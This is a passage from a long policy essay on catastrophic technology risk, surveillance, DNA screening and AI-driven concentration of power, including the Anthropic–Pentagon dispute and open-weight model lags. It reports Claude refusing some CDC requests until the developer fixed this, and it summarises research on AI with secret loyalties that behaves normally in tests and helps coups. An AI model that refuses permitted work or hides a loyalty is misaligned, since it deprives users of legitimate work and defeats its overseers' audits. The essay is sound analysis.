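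Hanson's point is evidence against a steady drift towards easy mass destruction, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. Nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of the largest bombs up to 1944. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen imagines a planet with carbon dioxide for air and magnesium dust for sand, where nothing would ordinarily burn. Its inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide fire absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to start one. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example shows how a long safe record could mislead people.

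In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that even if black balls exist, other inventions can counteract them. Better vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could make a new disease less dangerous. He concludes that faster and broader progress can make people safer.

Suppose ten inventions remain to be made, including one danger and its antidote, and they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the danger comes first half the time. If they arrive in two batches of five, it comes first only 28% of the time, because the two often arrive together. Faster progress also reduces the risk by shortening the wait for the antidote. If the danger has a 10% chance of causing disaster each year until the antidote arrives, the total chance of disaster is 65% over ten years and 41% over five.

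This reasoning is sound if every danger has an antidote that reaches people in time. Bostrom thinks there may never be an antidote to nuclear weapons. Even when one is possible, it may arrive too late. A laboratory might design a vaccine in days, but factories and clinics would still need to get it to billions of people, and faster research does not speed up that work as much.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković recommends mapping how possible technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can identify the dangerous ones before they are invented. He compares this to how a car mechanic doesn't know every part in detail but knows which ones tend to fail.

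A map could show which defences to develop first. But it would also recreate Szilard's dilemma, because a map good enough to steer researchers away from a weapon would show other people where to look for it. The most surprising discoveries would also be the hardest to map. Ćirković accepts that critics may call the task impossible, but thinks it is up to them to prove it.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be made compatible with liberty. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to do much less harm. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, so he thinks there is a lot of room for better designs. He does not yet have a design himself, but his aim is "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it can detect preparations for a catastrophe and cannot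 be used for much else.

Apple is a less encouraging example than it seems, because its customers can buy another phone and it cannot imprison them. A system that watched everyone would have neither limit. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before such a system could operate, so that those doing the policing would restrain one another. The parties would have to be truly independent, unlike the two agencies that were to hold the Clipper chip's keys, which belonged to the same government.

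### A tyranny that lasts

Tabarrok's other objection is that the remedy could be worse than the danger. A world surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush opponents and block inventions that might shift power to someone else. It would also want the AI and weapons that it denied to everyone else. He points out that states caused the human-made disasters that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for instance, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people.

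A reader commented that the essay overstates Bostrom's confidence in his position, since Bostrom discusses many of these dangers himself. Some of Tabarrok's examples were wars between states, which an effective world government might have prevented. But his argument that a world government would put its own survival first does not depend on those examples.

The economist Bryan Caplan had considered lasting tyranny a decade earlier, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Past totalitarian regimes did not stay totalitarian for long. As he notes in *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Competition also weakened totalitarianism, because it is hard to keep believing in a system when freer countries are plainly richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would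 not face that competition, since there would be no freer countries.

Caplan put a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy but could still turn totalitarian.

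Caplan acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and he told readers of Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. The gap between 0.1% and 25% may also exaggerate the effect of unification, because a world in which all countries had merged might already have gone wrong in other ways. In *Stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours notes that a regime would need to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and considers it unlikely that both would happen. But a world government set up to prevent catastrophe would already have taken the first step.

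Ćirković adds that tyranny may produce the people Bostrom fears. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. If Ćirković is right, though, oppressive policing would create more would-be destroyers for the police to stop. If it doubled their number to 16,000, police would have to halve the share of attempts they missed just to keep the danger the same.

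### Two unknown probabilities

The choice depends mainly on the chance *c* of devastation without central control and the chance *t* that central control becomes a permanent tyranny, both over the same long period. If control prevents a share *s* of devastations and tyranny is *k* times as bad as devastation, control is the better choice when *s* × *c* is greater than *k* × *t*.

| Chance of tyranny under control (*t*) | Devastations that control prevents (*s*) | How bad tyranny is compared with devastation (*k*) | Control is better if the chance of devastation (*c*) exceeds |
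|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | Equally bad | 5% |
| 25% | All | Equally bad | 25% |
| 25% | Half | Equally bad | 50% |
| 25% | Half | Twice as bad | Never |

Someone who accepts Caplan's 25% therefore needs a high estimate of *c* to favour a single world authority, even one that works perfectly. Nobody has a well-founded estimate. The missing trend that Hanson points out suggests that *c* is low for the near future, but the hypothesis covers every technology people may ever invent.

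The value of *k* is also debatable. A disaster that just met Bostrom's threshold would leave 85% of people alive and perhaps able to rebuild, while a permanent tyranny by definition never ends. Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. But a black ball could kill far more than 15% of people.

The table also leaves out partial control. States can strengthen policing without merging into one state. This should keep *t* lower, but it leaves a gap in any country whose government refuses. States can also guard a single dangerous technology without watching everyone.

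### The evidence from biology

Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field that could suddenly put mass destruction within many people's reach. The astronomer Martin Rees had given a similar warning in his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He expected that within ten to twenty years the world would face the threat of a lone fanatic with a biological weapon. Eighteen years later, no such attack is known. The newer worry is that AI could give beginners help that once only trained specialists could provide.

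In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology requests switched off.

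Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people with AI tended to get further through the steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, a basic skill, compared with 55% of those without it. The pooled estimate for all the tasks was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

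So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The models it used are also more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. But participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. The result shows that hands-on skill was still a serious barrier for beginners in 2025, but not what current models can do or how much they would help a trained biologist.

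Another barrier is the supply of synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. A government can have these companies check orders and customers without watching the whole population. Bostrom himself recommends leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers.

Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, asks the government to make it compulsory. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a firm that skips it may win business from firms that screen. This is Hobbes's problem on a small scale, since careful firms want a common power to bind their rivals. But the power they want is a regulator with one narrow task, under a government that voters can remove.

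On 5 November 2026 the American government took a step in that direction, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New American rules on synthetic DNA"), a summary of coverage in *Science*. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. They do not cover privately funded work or machines already in use, and the agency responsible for carrying out much of the plan has no assured budget for it.

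NTI calls on Congress to extend DNA screening beyond federal grantees in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A bill announced in Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) would require suppliers to screen all their orders and customers.

American rules do not bind suppliers abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks they could still spread. If foreign firms have to screen to sell to American customers, many may start screening without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on measures of their own. Wider screening would achieve a little of what Bostrom wants from global governance without creating a world authority.

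Bostrom warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA already weaken the choke point. Still, several imperfect barriers together can stop far more attempts than any one of them alone. If skill, materials, screening and ordinary police work each independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. Of Bostrom's 8,000 attempts, an average of 0.8 would succeed, without anyone having to wear a camera. Real barriers are less independent, because a trained biologist with a respectable employer could pass several of them at once.

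## AI in place of soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Bostrom's surveillance system would still need some people to run it, and those people could refuse. David Hume thought every government had this weakness. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he observed that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a tyrant such as the sultan of Egypt, he wrote, might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own soldiers like men, by their opinion.

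Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, took up Hume's remark in September 2026 in a personal essay that launched the team's blog. Ball argues that rulers have always had to bargain because they needed soldiers and police to use force, a bureaucracy to run the state, and workers whose taxes paid for both. Railways increased governments' need for citizens as soldiers, and missiles may have reduced it, but no technology has come close to removing all three needs. Ball fears that AI could. People might then keep voting but have little influence, because nobody in power would need anything from them.

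### Soldiers who can refuse

On 31 January 2011 Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the crowds demanding President Hosni Mubarak's resignation. He resigned eleven days later. Bahrain's monarchy faced a similar uprising that February and survived. Many of its police were recruits from Pakistan and other countries, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. Conscience was only part of the reason for the Egyptian army's restraint, since its generals also had their own interests to protect. But the contrast suggests why a ruler might prefer forces with no ties to the crowd, such as machines.

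To end a ruler's dependence on soldiers, AI would have to find and kill opponents, hold streets and buildings for months, and keep its own machines supplied and repaired, with hardly anyone involved who could refuse. No state has AI that can do this in late 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic described partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, as vital. He thought the best AI models were still too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

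A ruler could benefit long before machines could replace every soldier. If machines did nine-tenths of the work of a force of 100,000, the ruler would need only 10,000 loyal people and could choose them from one region, family or faith.

### Officials who can leak or resign

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third in line carried out the order that evening. The refusals hardly delayed Nixon, but the public could see from them that something was wrong, and he was out of office within ten months.

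Big projects involve more people who might object. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organisation has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. He calculates that having an AI model look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year at early 2026 prices, and he expects that cost to fall tenfold each year. His figure leaves out the cost of collecting the footage, much of which belongs to private owners. Using people instead, with one watcher for every hundred cameras around the clock, would require over four million employees, any of whom could tell a journalist about the surveillance.

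Of the three dependencies, the one on officials is probably the closest to ending. Models can already carry out long office tasks with little supervision, and American agencies use them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Officials still assign most of the work and sign the decisions. To replace them, AI would have to handle whole chains of decisions, so that no official saw enough to object.

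AI models can refuse too. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An official who refuses has to be persuaded, frightened or replaced, while a model that refuses can be retrained by its developer or swapped for another.

### Revenue without taxpayers

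Governments also have a selfish reason to look after people who pay tax. Suppose a government spends 100 on a child's schooling and later collects 150 in extra tax from the educated adult. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the child would fund the schooling. If AI pushes wages down until the extra tax is only 40, the government loses money on the schooling, so funding depends on voters demanding it or rulers caring about the child.

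This dependence would end only if AI generated most of the income that governments tax. That is still a long way off, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in about four-fifths of American federal revenue.

The nearest evidence of what might happen comes from countries with oil, where the government can pay its bills without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments taxed little and spent freely, which reduced demands for a say in government. They could also afford more internal security. Finally, oil wealth did less than other kinds of growth to produce an educated population in specialised jobs, which tends to help democracy.

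Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and that some may depend on oil because a weak government never developed much other industry. They followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on oil or minerals. They generally found no such effect, and in some results resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

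Part of this disagreement is about dates. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democratic after about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the world's oil industry and kept a large share of the profits. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm came when states began to collect that money. For AI, it would then matter a great deal whether the profits went to governments, private companies or the public.

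Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Its existing institutions decided what to do with the money. The state puts its oil income into a fund and plans to spend only about 3% of the fund's value in a typical year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, including 25% VAT on most purchases. Norway is good evidence that a windfall need not corrupt an established democracy, but it never became a state without taxpayers.

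Oil revenue frees rulers from depending on taxpayers, but even the richest oil monarchies need soldiers and officials, and they spend heavily to keep their citizens content. These monarchies therefore cannot show what would happen if a ruler no longer needed soldiers, officials or taxpayers. In 2011, oil revenue and foreign police had partly freed Bahrain's rulers from depending on two of these groups, taxpayers and local soldiers.

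### Seizing power with few helpers

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what a small group, or even one person, could do once AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

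They describe three dangers. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, such as military systems that obey even illegal orders from the president. The second is AI with secret loyalties, which behaves normally in tests but serves whoever tampered with its training. The third is that a few senior people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan and build up power until they could stage a coup. Hadshar adds hacking as another way to take over an army's machines.

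A simple calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose each helper a plotter needs has the same small chance of exposing the plot and decides independently.

| Helpers needed | Chance nobody exposes the plot, if each has a 1% chance of doing so | The same, if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

During a coup, soldiers watch one another, and many join whichever side seems to be winning. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Plotters can already manage with few active helpers, so AI may matter more after the coup, when the new regime has to govern people who do not want it. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, perhaps because so many people there would refuse to cooperate with the new rulers.

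Replacing 10,000 people with 10,000 copies of one model also removes the variety that makes large plots fail. The copies would probably all respond to an illegal order in the same way, either by reporting it, which would make the plot hopeless, or by obeying it. The outcome depends on how the developer trained the model and on who could alter it.

### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how most people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, soldiers, voters and consumers to function, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles.

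Competition alone can drive this process, without anyone plotting to seize power. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not. Governments that let AI draft rules and run agencies may respond faster than their rivals, and a government that insists on human officers may expect to lose a war. Each decision can be sensible and legal. The effects also reinforce one another. As workers earn a smaller share of income, they have less money to spend on politics. Governments then listen more to the owners of AI, who ask for rules that speed up the replacement of people.

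Arresting plotters or auditing models for hidden loyalties would not prevent this outcome. An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted could still contribute to it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it.

Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario that falls between the two. An American AI company gains seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI advisers, whose advice subtly favours the company. By 2035 the company's executives could seize control but don't need to, because they already get the outcome they want on every important decision.

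Pensioners are evidence that votes can protect people whose labour the government does not need. In most rich democracies they do little paid work and no military service, and they receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians work hard to please them. But elections bind a government only if somebody will enforce the result, and until now that has meant soldiers and officials who would refuse to serve a leader who lost. The loss of citizens' economic value is therefore most dangerous when AI also replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse.

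Hadshar also lists forces that work against the concentration of power. Competition could give consumers access to ever better models, and AI might help large numbers of people make decisions together. AI could also make governments more transparent. There is real pressure to replace people with AI, but that pressure does not determine who will control the AI.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

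These questions led to a lawsuit in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

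Amodei gave different reasons for opposing domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Much of the surveillance he feared was already lawful, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the models were not ready, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be essential. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use. If that was true, the two sides were arguing more about who would decide how the military used AI than about what the military would do with it.

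On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

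The government made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair hearing first, and had broken the law it relied on. Her evidence included an email of 4 March, sent after the designation, in which a senior department official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

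On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

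Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

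### A state without limits and a company with a switch

The government's critics think it will not accept a refusal. Patel, who like Ball signed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the department was entitled to buy from someone else but not to try to ruin the company. He adds that a government has many quieter ways to apply pressure. It grants permits for the power stations that data centres need, enforces competition law, and buys from the firms that supply Anthropic with chips and money.

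Its supporters think the company wanted a veto over elected leaders. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that officials answerable to the public should set the terms of war. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that no supplier should become embedded in military systems while keeping control over lawful operations. Patel partly agrees. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's Starlink satellite service during any war that Congress had not authorised. No army could safely rely on such a supplier, even though the condition might sound reasonable.

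A department memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But according to evidence before Judge Lin, which the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the military's requests to a deployed model, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department tests it first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government later dropped the claim about deployed models. The appeals court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

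A developer does have that slower kind of power, because it decides what its next model will refuse to do and whether to sell it. If a government used a model that ran on the developer's own computers, the developer could also cut off the government's access immediately.

The episode gives some idea of how much the government depended on Claude. Several civilian agencies blocked it within days, but the armed forces needed much longer. In September, officials were still preparing to finish moving classified work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The armed forces could switch because other companies were willing to supply them. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that those companies had never raised the same concerns.

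A ruler once needed thousands of people, such as Hume's soldiers and officials, to go along with an order. If AI does this work, the power to refuse may pass partly to the few executives who decide how a model is trained. They can refuse more effectively than any single soldier. But nobody elected them, and a government has far fewer people to threaten or replace.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

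One proposal is to train AI for the army and civil service to obey the law instead of a particular leader. Every copy would then act like an official who refuses an illegal order. But somebody has to decide what the law means, and Amodei's example of purchased data shows that the law can permit a lot. The Washington ruling also let the department treat restrictions inside a model as a reason to exclude its maker, so a company that chooses to build in such refusals may lose the contract to one that does not. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every supplier to build them in.

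Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most capable systems. Audits are worth having, but they may fail when they matter most. If one company's AI is far ahead, its auditors will have only weaker tools to examine it. Sharing access makes a lasting secret advantage less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse the systems. For this reason, Ball wants a balance of power that avoids both domination by a few and a world in which any individual could easily harm millions.

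They also advise governments to buy critical AI from several independent providers, in case one cuts off service or builds a hidden loyalty into its AI. But the Pentagon's dispute shows that a government with several suppliers can also turn to whichever one refuses the fewest requests. Patel expects that even if the companies all refused, this would stop working within a few years, because freely available models will be good enough to watch camera feeds.

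Ball suggests that every high-stakes action by an AI should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. That would help courts punish an official who acted illegally, but it would do little against a president who controlled the courts or whose power grab had already succeeded.

A common proposal for dealing with people's gradual loss of influence is to pay everyone a share of the profits from AI. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible, whereas people with no influence over their government would depend on its goodwill to keep receiving the payments.

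Keeping people in some posts by law is a blunter remedy, and competition between countries discourages it. A country that required a human decision for every shot might lose to one that did not. A rival gains little if a government polices its own streets with people, so a ban on autonomous weapons in domestic policing would put a country at less of a disadvantage than a ban in war. It would also keep in place the people whose refusal matters most in a coup. But machines built for a foreign war can be turned on a capital city, and a leader planning a coup would ignore the ban. The ban would work only if the people in charge of those machines could refuse to release them.

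## Whether the strongest AI stays in few hands

How much a ruler or a company could do with AI depends partly on whether anyone else has AI that is almost as good. A coup using the world's best model would be harder if the government's defenders had one only slightly worse.

Only a few companies make *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on one index of capabilities in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. All three companies are American.

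Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks from AI over the next five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it above 10% even with sensible precautions, though the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

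### The cost of staying at the frontier

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is more than most countries produce in a year. Not all of the money goes on AI, and much of the computing power is for running existing models, but a newcomer would still need billions of dollars to compete.

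The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Since 2022 the American government has used this dependence to restrict sales of the best chips to China.

Like the upstream farmer on Bali, whoever controls a choke point has to consider what others can do in return. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It announced broad export controls on them in October 2025, and within weeks China and the United States agreed to suspend some of their restrictions on each other.

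The chip restrictions have not kept Chinese companies far from the frontier. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) treats its size as proof that the restrictions failed to prevent a model this large. The restrictions may still have slowed Moonshot down, since nobody knows what it would have built with better chips.

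### AI that speeds up AI research

The high cost of building the strongest AI keeps out poor competitors but not rich ones. A leader could still become harder to catch if its AI helps build the next one.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews and internal data, including test scores for three models better than any the public has used. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

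Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Research also requires judgement about what to try next. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

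A large speed-up does not necessarily widen a lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and AI then doubles its pace. In a year it makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If its rival stays at the old rate, the lead grows from three months' worth of progress to 15. If similar AI doubles the rival's pace too, the lead stays at three months' worth, which the rival can now cover in six weeks.

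The rival's access to good AI therefore matters a great deal. Anyone can pay to use a public model, but only its developer can use an internal one. Heavy use is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few universities could pay that for each member of staff.

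### Cheaper models and open weights

Once a capability exists, its price tends to fall quickly. OpenAI cut the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026. AI Central reports that Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier in OpenAI's own tests, at about 6% of the cost. OpenAI credited more efficient software for the price cut, and AI Central thinks competition from Chinese models forced OpenAI to pass the savings on.

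Many of those Chinese models are *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 80.6% on a test of repairing real software, compared with 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. But V4-Pro's output cost $0.87 per million tokens (fragments of words), while Opus's cost $25. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the best open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it, as was also true of PGP in the 1990s.

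Methods spread too, as researchers publish papers and change employers. A company can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. In September American security agencies alleged that Moonshot had done this with Claude Fable 5. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, calls the claim "asserted, and unshown" in a report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If followers do rely on distillation, a leader could slow them down by keeping its best model to itself.

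Owning a copy of a model is also not enough to use it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla describes for running it includes at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people would have to rent a large model from a hosting company, which needs the same scarce chips as everyone else. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) warned in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models might do little to spread power if the leaders kept their advantage or if profiting from open models took a lot of capital.

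Usage and revenue figures fit that warning. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But companies with closed models took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, the latest period with a published figure. The supply of new open-weight models also depends on a few companies choosing to release them, and the Chinese government could tell most of those companies to stop.

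### What a lag of a few months means

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

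The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) 130 days, and Kimi K3 (July 2026) 95 days, so the lag at release shows no clear trend.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

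If capability doubles every *d* months and followers trail by *m* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*m*/*d*) times theirs. The table applies this formula to Raschka's two lags and to two others. Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months to METR's data, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and computer security.

| What trails the frontier | Reported by | Lag (*m*) | Leader ahead by, if *d* = 7 months | Leader ahead by, if *d* = 3.6 months |
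|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Raschka | 3.1 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Open-weight models on METR's tasks | Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Best American open-weight model | Raschka | 5.8 months | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Best open-weight model for computer security | Barry | 6.5 months | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Followers 4.4 months behind would manage about 17 hours at the slower pace of progress but fewer than 12 at the faster one. To keep the ratio they had at the slower pace, they would have to cut their lag to about 2.3 months.

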